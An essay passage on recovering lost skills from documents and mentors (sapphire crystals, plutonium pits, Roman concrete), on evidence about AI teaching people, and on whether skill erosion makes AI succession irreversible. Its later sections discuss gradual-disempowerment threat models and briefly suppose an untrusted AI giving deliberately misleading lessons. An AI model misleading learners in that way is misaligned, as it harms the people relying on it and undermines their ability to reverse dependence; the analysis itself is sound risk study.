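Here *f* is the number of vibrations per second, and *τ* is the time in seconds that the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. Physicists wanted a material with a very high *Q* for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the Russian crystals, a *Q* of 400 million gives a *τ* of 53 minutes, while a *Q* of 50 million gives less than seven minutes.

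To measure *Q*, physicists hang a small sapphire cylinder in a vacuum from a loop of thread around its middle. They set it vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off, and watch the vibration die away with a laser. The difficulty is that the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all drain energy too, and these losses add up:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(apparatus).

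If the crystal's own *Q* is 400 million but the apparatus would limit even a perfect crystal to 50 million, the physicists will measure about 44 million. Mistakes therefore make an excellent crystal look ordinary, but hardly ever the reverse.

The Moscow group had published some of what the others needed. Its book, published in English in 1985, has a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread and says that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. The Glasgow group used steel piano wire, a commercial laboratory grease, and suspensions about as long as those planned for the detectors.

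In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high *Q* in either place. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without getting a *Q* above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after about 90 hours of work in one week, they measured a *Q* of more than 100 million. By September, a member of the Glasgow team had reportedly repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

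Chekhov used fine silk thread and kept it very short, because a long thread is more likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also accepted a poorer vacuum for the exploratory runs, which halved the two and a half hours the Glasgow group had been spending on pumping out the air before each one. To grease the silk, he first hung the crystal from a thicker thread rubbed with lard, which left a narrow ring of fat for the fine thread to sit in. Sometimes he ran the fine thread along the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used.

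Most of this knowledge would have fitted on a page. Once somebody realised that the length of the thread and the choice of silk mattered, they could say so. The right amount of grease is harder to describe. One of the Glasgow physicists, who could "sort of tell" from the look of the ring, thought that a slightly disappointing run had probably had too little. But photographs of good and bad rings, or a figure for the weight of the grease, might have taught a newcomer much of this.

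The Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same *Q*, they used to accept it as the crystal's true value, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. They were willing to copy him because they already believed the Russian result. A few days of watching the Moscow group work had convinced them before they had seen a high *Q* themselves, and they kept believing it through months of failure.

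Collins therefore proposed that scientific papers should record how hard an experiment was. In an invented example, a laboratory reports that it took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs to get the first result, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs of two hours each. Such a note would take a few lines. Later readers would not learn from it what to adjust, but they would know that fifty failures were not yet a reason to doubt the record.

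Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to missing know-how. Some Western scientists also doubted the Russian result, and others suspected that Moscow had special crystals left over from military work. Visits were not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group reported briefly in July 1999 that it had repeated the measurement independently, using tungsten wire. As with the TEA laser, published accounts left out things that mattered, but most of those things could be put into words.

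### Records and mentors at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory is the only place in the United States where technicians now make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, so it can't hire anyone who already knows how. It still uses the production records from the closed Rocky Flats plant, whose workers made thousands of pits, but it does not expect new technicians to learn from the records alone.

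Technicians handle plutonium inside gloveboxes, sealed steel compartments with long gloves attached to openings in the side. Since 2020 the laboratory's training academy has taught nearly 1,000 people to use them. Trainees attend lectures, read the procedures and take written tests, then practise in a mock laboratory with no radioactive material and at most three trainees per instructor. One instructor with 19 years of glovebox experience taught a visiting writer to pick up a roll of tape with all her fingers curled around it, because pinching strains the hand. That instruction is easy to write down, but the writer still needed several tries to do it. Technicians who pass then learn particular steps of production from mentors, and they have to requalify every two years.

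In eight years the laboratory has also made more than 100 films of its experts explaining processes and past decisions. Film can preserve some ostensive knowledge, and an interviewer can ask about things an expert would not have thought to mention. But people who wait until the end of a career to record their decisions have probably forgotten some of the reasons for them. The team designing the W93 warhead is instead writing down its decisions as it makes them, which should be more reliable.

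The laboratory has gathered the essential reading for newcomers to the W93 in one place, which it estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching. That helps, but it is less than a week and a half of work in an apprenticeship of at least five years. Even people with doctorates and excellent documents need a lot of time with teachers, although recorded lectures should let students on the laboratory's three-year course do more of the work in their own time.

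Good teachers may be harder to find than documents. More than half of the laboratory's staff have worked there for less than five years, and Brian Albright, a senior physicist, says this makes mentoring and passing on knowledge difficult.

All of this comes from the laboratory's own magazine, whose editors have no reason to dwell on failures. The laboratory also can't tell how much newcomers could do with the documents alone, because they always have experienced colleagues to ask. No one has tested how far good engineers could get with only the Rocky Flats files and an empty building.

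### Roman concrete

Nobody today can learn to make concrete from a Roman builder, so modern knowledge of the Romans' methods comes from a few ancient texts and from what they built.

Roman builders burned limestone to make quicklime. Quicklime reacts violently with water, giving off heat and turning into slaked lime. Slaked lime mixed with volcanic ash and more water slowly forms a binder that hardens even under the sea. Any leftover lime absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and turns back into calcite, the main mineral in limestone.

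The architect Vitruvius, in the first century BC, and Pliny the Elder, about a century later, recorded many of the ingredients of Roman concrete. They called for pure white limestone and distinguished two main kinds of volcanic ash, which *Discovery of a Roman Quarry* traces to the hills near Rome and to the Gulf of Pozzuoli, near Naples. Vitruvius recommended one part lime to three parts ash for buildings on land. But in 2017 the geologist Marie Jackson told the University of Utah that the recipe for harbour concrete was "completely lost". She had searched the ancient texts without finding exactly how builders mixed it.

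Laboratory work on surviving Roman harbours has explained what the Romans could only observe. Pliny knew that concrete in the sea grew stronger with time. Jackson and her colleagues found that a rare mineral, aluminous tobermorite, had grown in gaps in the concrete, where its fibres and plates help to stop cracks. Jackson told the American Ceramic Society that the work was "essentially a validation of Pliny's observations". The Romans could not have recorded this explanation because seeing the mineral growth takes modern instruments.

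The method of mixing has been harder to recover. Vitruvius appears to say that builders slaked the lime before adding the other ingredients. But Roman mortar is full of small white lumps of lime, which researchers had attributed to causes such as poor burning or careless mixing. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, examined lumps from a city wall at Privernum, near Rome, and concluded that the builders had put quicklime straight into the mortar. They suggested that this left lumps of reactive lime, which could later dissolve and fill cracks. They then added quicklime to a modern mixture of Portland cement, fly ash, sand and water, and the hardened mixture sealed cracks up to half a millimetre wide.

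Better evidence came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 buried a building site mid-construction. According to MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*, a team led by Admir Masic, who had also worked on the Privernum wall, found a dry pile of volcanic ash already mixed with pieces of quicklime. The workers had evidently meant to add water later. Masic, who had by then studied Roman concrete for nearly a decade, now suspects that people have misread Vitruvius, who also mentions heat during mixing. Live Science points out that Pliny clearly describes how quicklime reacts with water. If Masic is right, the texts contained a clue that readers overlooked for centuries, much as a reader could overlook the short thread in the Moscow group's diagram.

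Not everyone accepts that the lumps prove hot mixing. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a piece of concrete from a second-century AD latrine at Hadrian's Villa. They saw textures similar to those that others had attributed to hot mixing, but thought that incomplete burning, partial slaking and slow reaction with the air explained them more simply. All the lime in the sample had turned to calcite, so they could not tell whether a particle had gone in as quicklime or as slaked lime. They also estimated that the builders had used about two parts of ash to one of lime, whereas Vitruvius recommended three to one.

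This weakens the argument based on Privernum, where the researchers had only the finished wall to study. It doesn't contradict the evidence from Pompeii, since builders could have used different methods in different places. Hot mixing now seems well established at one site in Pompeii in AD 79, but it is still unclear how common the method was.

It is also uncertain how much better Roman concrete is. The American Ceramic Society reports an estimate that Roman harbour structures last about a hundred times as long as modern ones in seawater. Zhu and colleagues warn against assuming that Roman concrete is more durable in general, because modern structures usually fail when the steel inside them rusts, and the Romans used no steel. The comparison also favours the Romans because researchers can sample only the structures that survived. Masic has founded a company that applies lessons from Roman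 concrete, which is another reason for independent tests.

Researchers have recovered a good deal of Roman practice without a living practitioner, but they have not revived the trade. The mixture that healed its own cracks was based on Portland cement, and today's builders learned to make strong concrete without knowing how the Romans did it.

### What makes recovery from records easier

Surviving objects help because they prove that the thing can be done and give people something to compare with their own attempts. But a finished product can hide how it was made, as the calcite at Hadrian's Villa does. Researchers learned more about mixing from the heap of dry ingredients at Pompeii than they could have from a completed wall. An organisation that is closing a production line may therefore want to keep samples from every stage, including some rejected ones, as well as the final product.

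A neighbouring trade helps because its members can fill in what the documents leave out. Collins thought the Moscow and Glasgow groups did not need to exchange any uncognizable knowledge, since both had already learned to do experimental physics. Similarly, the people who analysed Roman mortar knew a great deal about modern cement.

Quick tests help because people have to find the details missing from the records by trial and error. Suppose five details are missing and each has four plausible options. If the result gets a little better whenever one detail is right, a team can settle them one at a time in at most 20 trials. If nothing works until all five are right, the team may need as many as 4^5, or 1,024, trials.

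| | One day per trial | Three months per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each detail improves the result separately (20 trials) | 20 days | 5 years |
| Nothing works until all five are right (1,024 trials) | Nearly 3 years | 256 years |

These are the longest times for a team that runs one trial at a time, and a team that understood the science could rule out many combinations in advance. Even an incomplete record can be worth keeping, because one that settles just two of the five details cuts the number of combinations from 1,024 to 64.

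The sapphire experiment was closer to the easy case, because every run gave a number and the physicists could see whether an adjustment had raised it. Roman concrete is only partly an easy case. A laboratory can find out within weeks whether a crack has closed, but not whether a wall will stand for 2,000 years. Researchers could therefore reproduce the Roman method exactly and still not know whether it explains why the surviving walls lasted.

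The researchers studying Roman concrete also had no deadline, whereas a country that needs a warhead material or a signalling system by a certain date may not have time for even the easy kind of search.

The neighbouring trades may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve on purpose. An organisation can store samples and record its failures, but it can't keep a whole profession in work just to keep its archive usable. People who write technical documents leave out whatever any competent colleague would know. If those colleagues' trades disappear too, later readers may not be able to fill in what was left out.

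## Can AI teach people a capability they have lost?

An AI system might supply some of the background that old documents leave out, because its training covers far more writing than any person could read. People could use AI to find and organise what earlier workers recorded, to pick up habits it has learned from skilled workers, or to get coaching while they practise. Researchers have studied all three uses, but nearly always with skills that many people still have.

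### Searching eighty years of documents

The archive at Los Alamos holds tens of millions of documents on nuclear weapons, including the Rocky Flats records. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built an AI tool called Terrier to help its researchers search them.

Engineers first built a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and the links between them that a computer can use. They interviewed weapons experts to find out which concepts mattered, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory they worked on the map for most of a decade. Software then turned scanned pages, some of them handwritten, into text and linked each document to a part of the map, but the early software often misread pages and so misfiled them. Over the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now summarise each document and pick out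 keywords, which experts can review.

A researcher types a question into Terrier about how part of a weapon was designed or made. Terrier returns results from the relevant documents instead of composing a general answer, and the researcher can ask follow-up questions. Terrier covers more than two million documents so far.

Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the programme, thinks people would do the cataloguing better. But the team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents, not counting the new ones that arrive daily. In 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated that the archive's staff would need more than 400 years for 2.4 million files they had already scanned. These are rough figures for different sets of documents, but both suggest that if people had done the work, most of the archive would have stayed practically unsearchable.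 Reports that nobody can find are of little use, so Terrier may well have restored some knowledge already.

AI can't retrieve what nobody wrote down, such as the impurity in Fogbank. If anyone had kept reports of earlier bad batches, a search might have found them, and the team would at least have known where to look.

Researchers also have to recognise a useful answer. The Glasgow physicists could have found the Moscow group's diagram in seconds and still assumed the short thread was only schematic. An AI system might have pointed out that the thread was oddly short, but only if it had some reason to treat the length as important.

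Terrier also depended on experts who were still available to interview. They said which concepts mattered, and they can notice when a language model has misunderstood a document. An organisation that built such a tool after its experts had gone could still have a language model read all its documents, but nobody could check the result. Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for Terrier, writes that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases" and have to pass between people. The laboratory has not reported whether Terrier helps newcomers become competent sooner.

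### What support workers kept when the AI failed

An AI system can also learn from skilled work that nobody has ever described. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' typed questions about business software. Their employer gradually introduced an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that read each conversation and suggested what to say next. The workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company that developed the assistant continued to train it on conversations, particularly those of the best workers.

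Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent and the most skilled fifth hardly at all. New workers who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. The weaker workers also began to write more like the stronger ones. An apprenticeship has roughly the same effect, but here the experts never met the novices and nobody had to put the experts' methods into words.

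These gains would be little evidence of skill if they disappeared along with the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check whether they did because the system sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of conversations in which it offered no suggestions rose to nearly 100 per cent during that outage, from 30 to 40 per cent on a normal day.

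Workers seem to have learned from using the assistant. Their conversations were 10 to 15 per cent shorter with it than before it arrived, and during outages, when they got no suggestions, conversations were still 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before it arrived. After one month of using the assistant, workers were barely faster during outages than they had originally been, but after three months they were clearly faster.

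Only workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Those who usually ignored them were no faster during outages, even after long access to the assistant. This suggests that experience alone does not explain the improvement, but the workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who followed it may already have been keener to learn.

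Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on those days. Conversations were oddly shorter with the assistant broken than with it working, which suggests that imprecision, different problems or both affected the figures. The researchers also knew only how long each conversation took, not whether the worker solved the problem, and a worker can finish quickly by doing a worse job. Above all, an outage of a few hours can't show how much people would remember after a year. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

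Still, these workers seem to have learned by using the AI's words, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned little if they just let the assistant write their code. Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains the difference. A support worker who tries a suggested phrase sees how the customer reacts and can soon try it on another. A person who pastes in a finished answer may get no such practice. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences between the two jobs.

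If a firm's best support workers all left, the system could still suggest roughly what they would have said. But customer support is unusually easy to preserve this way, because the work consists of conversations that the computer records in full. A machinist leaves behind only a finished part and perhaps a form. Even in customer support, the system made no suggestions on topics for which it had too few examples, and knowledge of how to handle rare problems, held by only one or two people, is often what a trade loses first.

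The supply of good examples could also shrink. The best workers followed more of the system's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions would then have less original work to learn from and might handle new problems poorly. They saw no such decline during the study. Workers who got a more recent version improved about as much in their first month as those who had started with an earlier one.

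### Learning from programs that beat everyone

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a world champion at the board game Go. Other very strong programs followed, and players could study with them, which gave top players a better teacher than any human.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

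The players could have done this by memorising the programs' usual openings, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's top choice, and those moves had improved too. Players also chose better moves between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. They also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line. Memorisation can't easily explain all this, and players seem to have learned something more general.

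A natural experiment makes it less likely that other changes in the Go world caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a study of Korean professionals in the army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that the quality of play stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program became available that anyone could run. By then AlphaGo's famous games had been public for almost a year. Players apparently gained less from reading those games than from having a program they could query, just as reading the published papers was not enough to learn how to build a TEA laser. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

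All these studies use a program to judge the human players. On the scale in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a player scores a perfect zero by choosing the program's move. This is reasonable in Go, because a program's strength can be proved by its wins. In most trades it would be much harder to find a judge that everyone trusted.

The Go players already knew the game very well, and much of what they learned probably refined ideas they already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something that no person knew. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The researchers looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked.

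As AlphaZero considers a position, it computes a long list of numbers, *z*, that represents what it has worked out about the position. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with a worse one that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for another list of numbers, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to leave out anything irrelevant. Each *v* was a candidate for an idea that guided AlphaZero's play.

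To find which candidates could be taught, the researchers showed examples of each to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept only those it learned from. This eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles that depended on the surviving ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles that used the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. One went from none out of 12 to five out of 12, while another improved only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. As a group, they did better on eight of the 13 ideas and worse on two.

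The experiment is the closest that anyone seems to have come to showing AI teaching people something no living person knew, although it had no comparison group and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They learned from examples, much as an apprentice does. Nobody explained the ideas, named them or told the grandmasters which puzzles went together. Learners with less talent may need more help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, notes that models can now explain their moves in English.

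Chess and Go are very favourable cases, however, because their rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself and find out at once who won. An AI system trying to rediscover how to make a warhead material would need a plant in which to run trials, or a simulation good enough to replace one. Los Alamos lacked such a simulation when it considered a substitute for Fogbank. AI might still do this research much faster than people could, but people would then learn what the AI had discovered, which might not be what the old workers knew. That would be just as good for most purposes, but not if they needed an exact copy.

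### Practising with a tutor

Few people who want to recover a trade will be world champions at something similar, so most will need a lot of ordinary practice. An AI tutor could watch them practice and correct their mistakes. Most of the research on AI tutoring comes from schools and universities.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils learning mathematics. The trial ran in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, where about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised as usual, others could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a version that used guidance from teachers and held back the answers.

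During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The guided tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did not do significantly better than pupils who had practised without AI.

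The practice scores were therefore almost useless as a guide to what pupils could do by themselves. Pupils who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A society that tried to relearn its old skills from AI could likewise overestimate its progress if it judged by work that people did with AI available.

The trial tested GPT-4 in one subject at one school, and later results are mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked through 1,686 papers for Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) and found only 52 with strong causal evidence, 42 of which concerned tools for students. Students seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

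Some of the newer trials conflict with the Turkish one. In a study of 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Withholding answers is evidently not enough to make a good tutor. The guided tutor in Turkey also had teachers' advice on what pupils were likely to need, which may have mattered more than withholding answers.

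The most encouraging result for coaching comes from a five-month programming course in which 770 Taiwanese high school students all had the same AI tutor. For some students, software also chose the next exercise to suit how they were working, while the rest followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI, and beginners gained the most. The effect is modest, but it lasted through a whole course and came from fitting the order of exercises to each student, which a human instructor with thirty students can't easily do.

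A human partner may still be better for some things. In one small experiment, 22 programmers did tasks with either an AI coding assistant or another person, then worked alone about a week later. Those who had used the AI declined more than those who had worked with a person.

Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last long. A few studies tested people three days to a week later, and some of the gains remained. To replace an apprenticeship, tutoring would have to work over years. But nearly all the people in these trials were students. Someone who once had a skill usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, and might need little more from a tutor than a plan and some correction. Nobody seems to have tested AI tutoring on people returning to a trade.

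A tutor also has to recognize a good attempt. This is easy in school mathematics, because the right answers are known and teachers can say which mistakes are common. If a trade had no surviving practitioners, nobody could write the kind of guidance that seems to have protected the Turkish pupils.

### Skills that need hands

Typing answers to a tutor is also very different from making something. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help beginners do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. The participants worked in a real laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

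Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 40 per cent to finish with AI and 19 per cent without. So few people finished that the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and most of the models in it were released before it began and are now well over a year old. Current models are much stronger, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI could help today. Stronger models will not necessarily close the gap, though. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it, but they were solving problems on a computer, and the AI models often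 did better alone than the beginners using them. It seems that people can fail to get a right answer that the AI could give, and at a laboratory bench they also have to put that answer into practice.

Participants in the laboratory trial had AI available throughout, so the trial measured how well they could work with its help. It did not test what they could do afterwards without AI, so it does not show whether AI can restore a human capability.

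### When AI is the only teacher

None of these studies shows people regaining a skill that no living person has. The table compares what each of them did test.

| Case | Where the AI's knowledge came from | Did living people already have the skill? | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | Documents, with experts' help in organising them | Mostly | None reported |
| Customer support | Conversations of other workers | Yes | Minutes or hours, during outages |
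| Go | Mainly programs' own play | Yes, but not at the programs' level | Professional games |
| Chess ideas from AlphaZero | The program's own play | Skilled at chess, but without these ideas | New puzzles after the lesson |
| School mathematics | General training, plus teachers' guidance for one tool | Yes | An exam |
| Laboratory biology | General training | Yes | None |

AI could probably help most while some practitioners are still working. In the example of the trade with 300 specialists, recovery was much faster if each specialist could teach several people at once. An AI coach that handled routine corrections might let specialists take on more trainees, and the specialists could catch its mistakes. The support workers seem to have learned a lot with AI help that their managers had no time to teach.

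If the specialists have gone, people have to rely on AI for everything the records leave out, so the AI has to be available when they need it. During an outage, the support workers could use only what they had already learned, because the AI that assisted them was also their teacher. A society that hands work to AI and counts on AI to teach it back is in a similar position, because it would most likely want the work back quickly when the AI had failed or people had been forced to switch it off.

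People could protect themselves by keeping copies of a model on computers they control. A copy would still be available after human experts had retired or forgotten the skill, and unlike an archive it could answer questions. This may be the best argument that AI could make lost skills easier to recover than ever before. But people would also need working computers, replacement parts and someone who knew how to run the model, and they might have handed some of that work to AI too.

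The AI would also have to be correct, with no expert to check it. Suppose a process has 20 steps, and the AI describes each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole process right is *p*^20, which is only 36 per cent when *p* is 0.95 and 82 per cent when *p* is 0.99. Learners could find the mistakes by testing, as researchers studying Roman concrete do, but some tests are slow or dangerous. AI can also make people worse at noticing errors. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 consultants in which those using AI were 19 per cent less likely to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. Those consultants were experienced professionals, and people relearning a vanished trade would have much less experience with which to judge the AI's answers.

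Finally, AI can't teach people if it refuses to or its owners don't allow it. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters turned off, which the public would not normally get for sensitive work. These restrictions are sensible, but someone would have to be able to lift them for people who need to learn. A more awkward problem arises if people want the work back because they no longer trust the AI. They would have to learn from the system they distrust, and would have trouble telling a poor lesson from a deliberately misleading one.

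Researchers could test AI teaching more directly by giving two groups of engineers a workshop and the records of a discontinued product, giving only one group AI, and comparing what each group made with a surviving original. They could then ask the engineers to make another without AI. They would have to choose the product carefully. A current model has probably been trained on Collins's accounts of the TEA laser, including the advice to keep the capacitor lead short, so a group that built the laser with AI would mainly be benefiting from what Collins, a sociologist, learned by interviewing its builders while they were still alive.

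## Does the erosion of human skill make AI succession hard to reverse?

AI could take over so much work during a long reflection that people would no longer be free to reject AI succession at the end of it. In steps, the argument is:

1. People who postpone the decision on AI succession need to be able to refuse it later.
2. Refusing means no longer depending on the AI systems that do essential work, so there have to be people who can run that work.
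3. People lose this ability when they stop practising and stop training successors, without anyone deciding that they should.
4. Once they have lost it, they may not have enough time to restore it.
5. Handing work to AI can therefore settle the question of succession before anyone has answered it.

### Where the steps come from

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who proposed the long reflection, both thought humanity should delay choosing its long-term future. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its potential, as *What is existential security* explains. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his hope that people could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". MacAskill was asked where society ought to be going in a 2018 interview,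 Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He said that "the key thing is to punt it", and to keep as many options open as possible in the meantime.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage in which MacAskill imagines obedient "lapdog AIs" running the economy, and people telling them to work out what is right and do it. MacAskill calls this reckless, but he is objecting to letting AI decide what is right, not to the loss of human skills. He seems to assume that an AI-run economy would leave people's options open. The claim that lost skills would make AI succession hard to reverse contradicts that assumption, but this claim is an inference, and MacAskill might well reject it.

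The third step has more support. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how companies might replace staff with AI to keep up with rivals, until people had little reason to learn anything. People would then no longer understand how their civilisation works and would depend on AI completely, a condition the paper calls enfeeblement. In an accompanying story, people begin by letting AI draft their emails, then business speeds up until only AI can follow it, and reversing the process becomes "intractable". The story is only an illustration, and the better evidence that people lose unused skills comes from pilots, factories and trainees.

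Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of human skill can start before AI can do the work. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to take over translation within a few years, fewer of them will train as translators, and the resulting shortage will make AI translation more necessary.

Several writers have suggested that people might be unable to restore what they lose to AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many small, individually reasonable decisions to delegate could make reversal practically impossible, even if people saw the danger by then. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, warns that if people need AI to survive, they may have trouble getting rid of AI that harms them. Neither work estimates how long restoration would take.

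MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that society should reflect before taking any "drastic actions" that might lock in its values. This is the usual advice about the long reflection, and it appears to leave a gap, though that is again an inference. A government could follow the rule strictly and still lose the ability to refuse succession by cutting training budgets, since such cuts are not drastic actions.

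The proposed length of the reflection makes this worse. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. If a career lasts 30 years, a skill has to pass to new people ten times in three centuries, and more than 300 times in 10,000 years. Institutions would have to keep teaching the skill, because people couldn't rely on remembering how they used to work.

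### How much is the option worth?

Economists' standard tool for analyzing choices that can't be undone is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision to develop a piece of wild land. New information may later show that the land is worth more undeveloped, but an owner who has already built on it can't use that information. Arrow and Fisher showed that the owner should count this lost flexibility as a cost of building, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks.

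For human skills, a simple version is

value of upkeep = *p* × (*f*₀ − *f*₁) × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that people will want to reverse course, and *L* is how much they lose if they want to but can't. The chance that restoration fails is *f*₀ if nobody has kept up the skills and *f*₁ if somebody has. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* at 10 per cent and *L* at 1,000.

| Chance of failure without upkeep | Chance of failure with upkeep | Value of upkeep |
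|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 1% | 0% | 1 |

If upkeep costs 40, it is worth it only in the first row. Upkeep is worth 50 times as much in the first row as in the last, even though the chance that people will want to reverse course and the amount they could lose are the same in both. So two people can agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about upkeep if one of them thinks lost skills are easy to restore.

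*f*₀ should be the chance that restoration fails in the situations where people would want the work back. An organisation that practises a restart with its AI helping, and fails one time in ten, might put the value of upkeep at 10. But people would be especially likely to want the work back after the AI had gone wrong, when they could not rely on it to teach them. If restoration fails half the time in those conditions, the value is 50.

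Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *L* for AI succession. Someone who thinks humanity's whole future is at stake will choose an enormous *L*, and then even a 1 per cent chance of failure justifies a lot of spending. The same reasoning would justify spending on almost any other precaution, so it doesn't show that maintaining human skills is the best use of the money.

### Skills nobody needs back

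Many skills can disappear without harm. Few people today can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and this does not endanger society. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that people have always handed mental work to tools such as writing, and that this has often reorganised their thinking rather than made it worse. They think the risk comes from unstructured delegation, not deskilling itself. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that more delegation can be worthwhile if it frees people to acquire more valuable expertise.

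This objection is right about most skills, which narrows the argument. To refuse succession, people would need to keep up supplies of food, water, power and medicine, run or shut down the computers, and teach others to do the same. They could manage even if they did much of this less efficiently than AI, and they would not need to take over the rest of its work.

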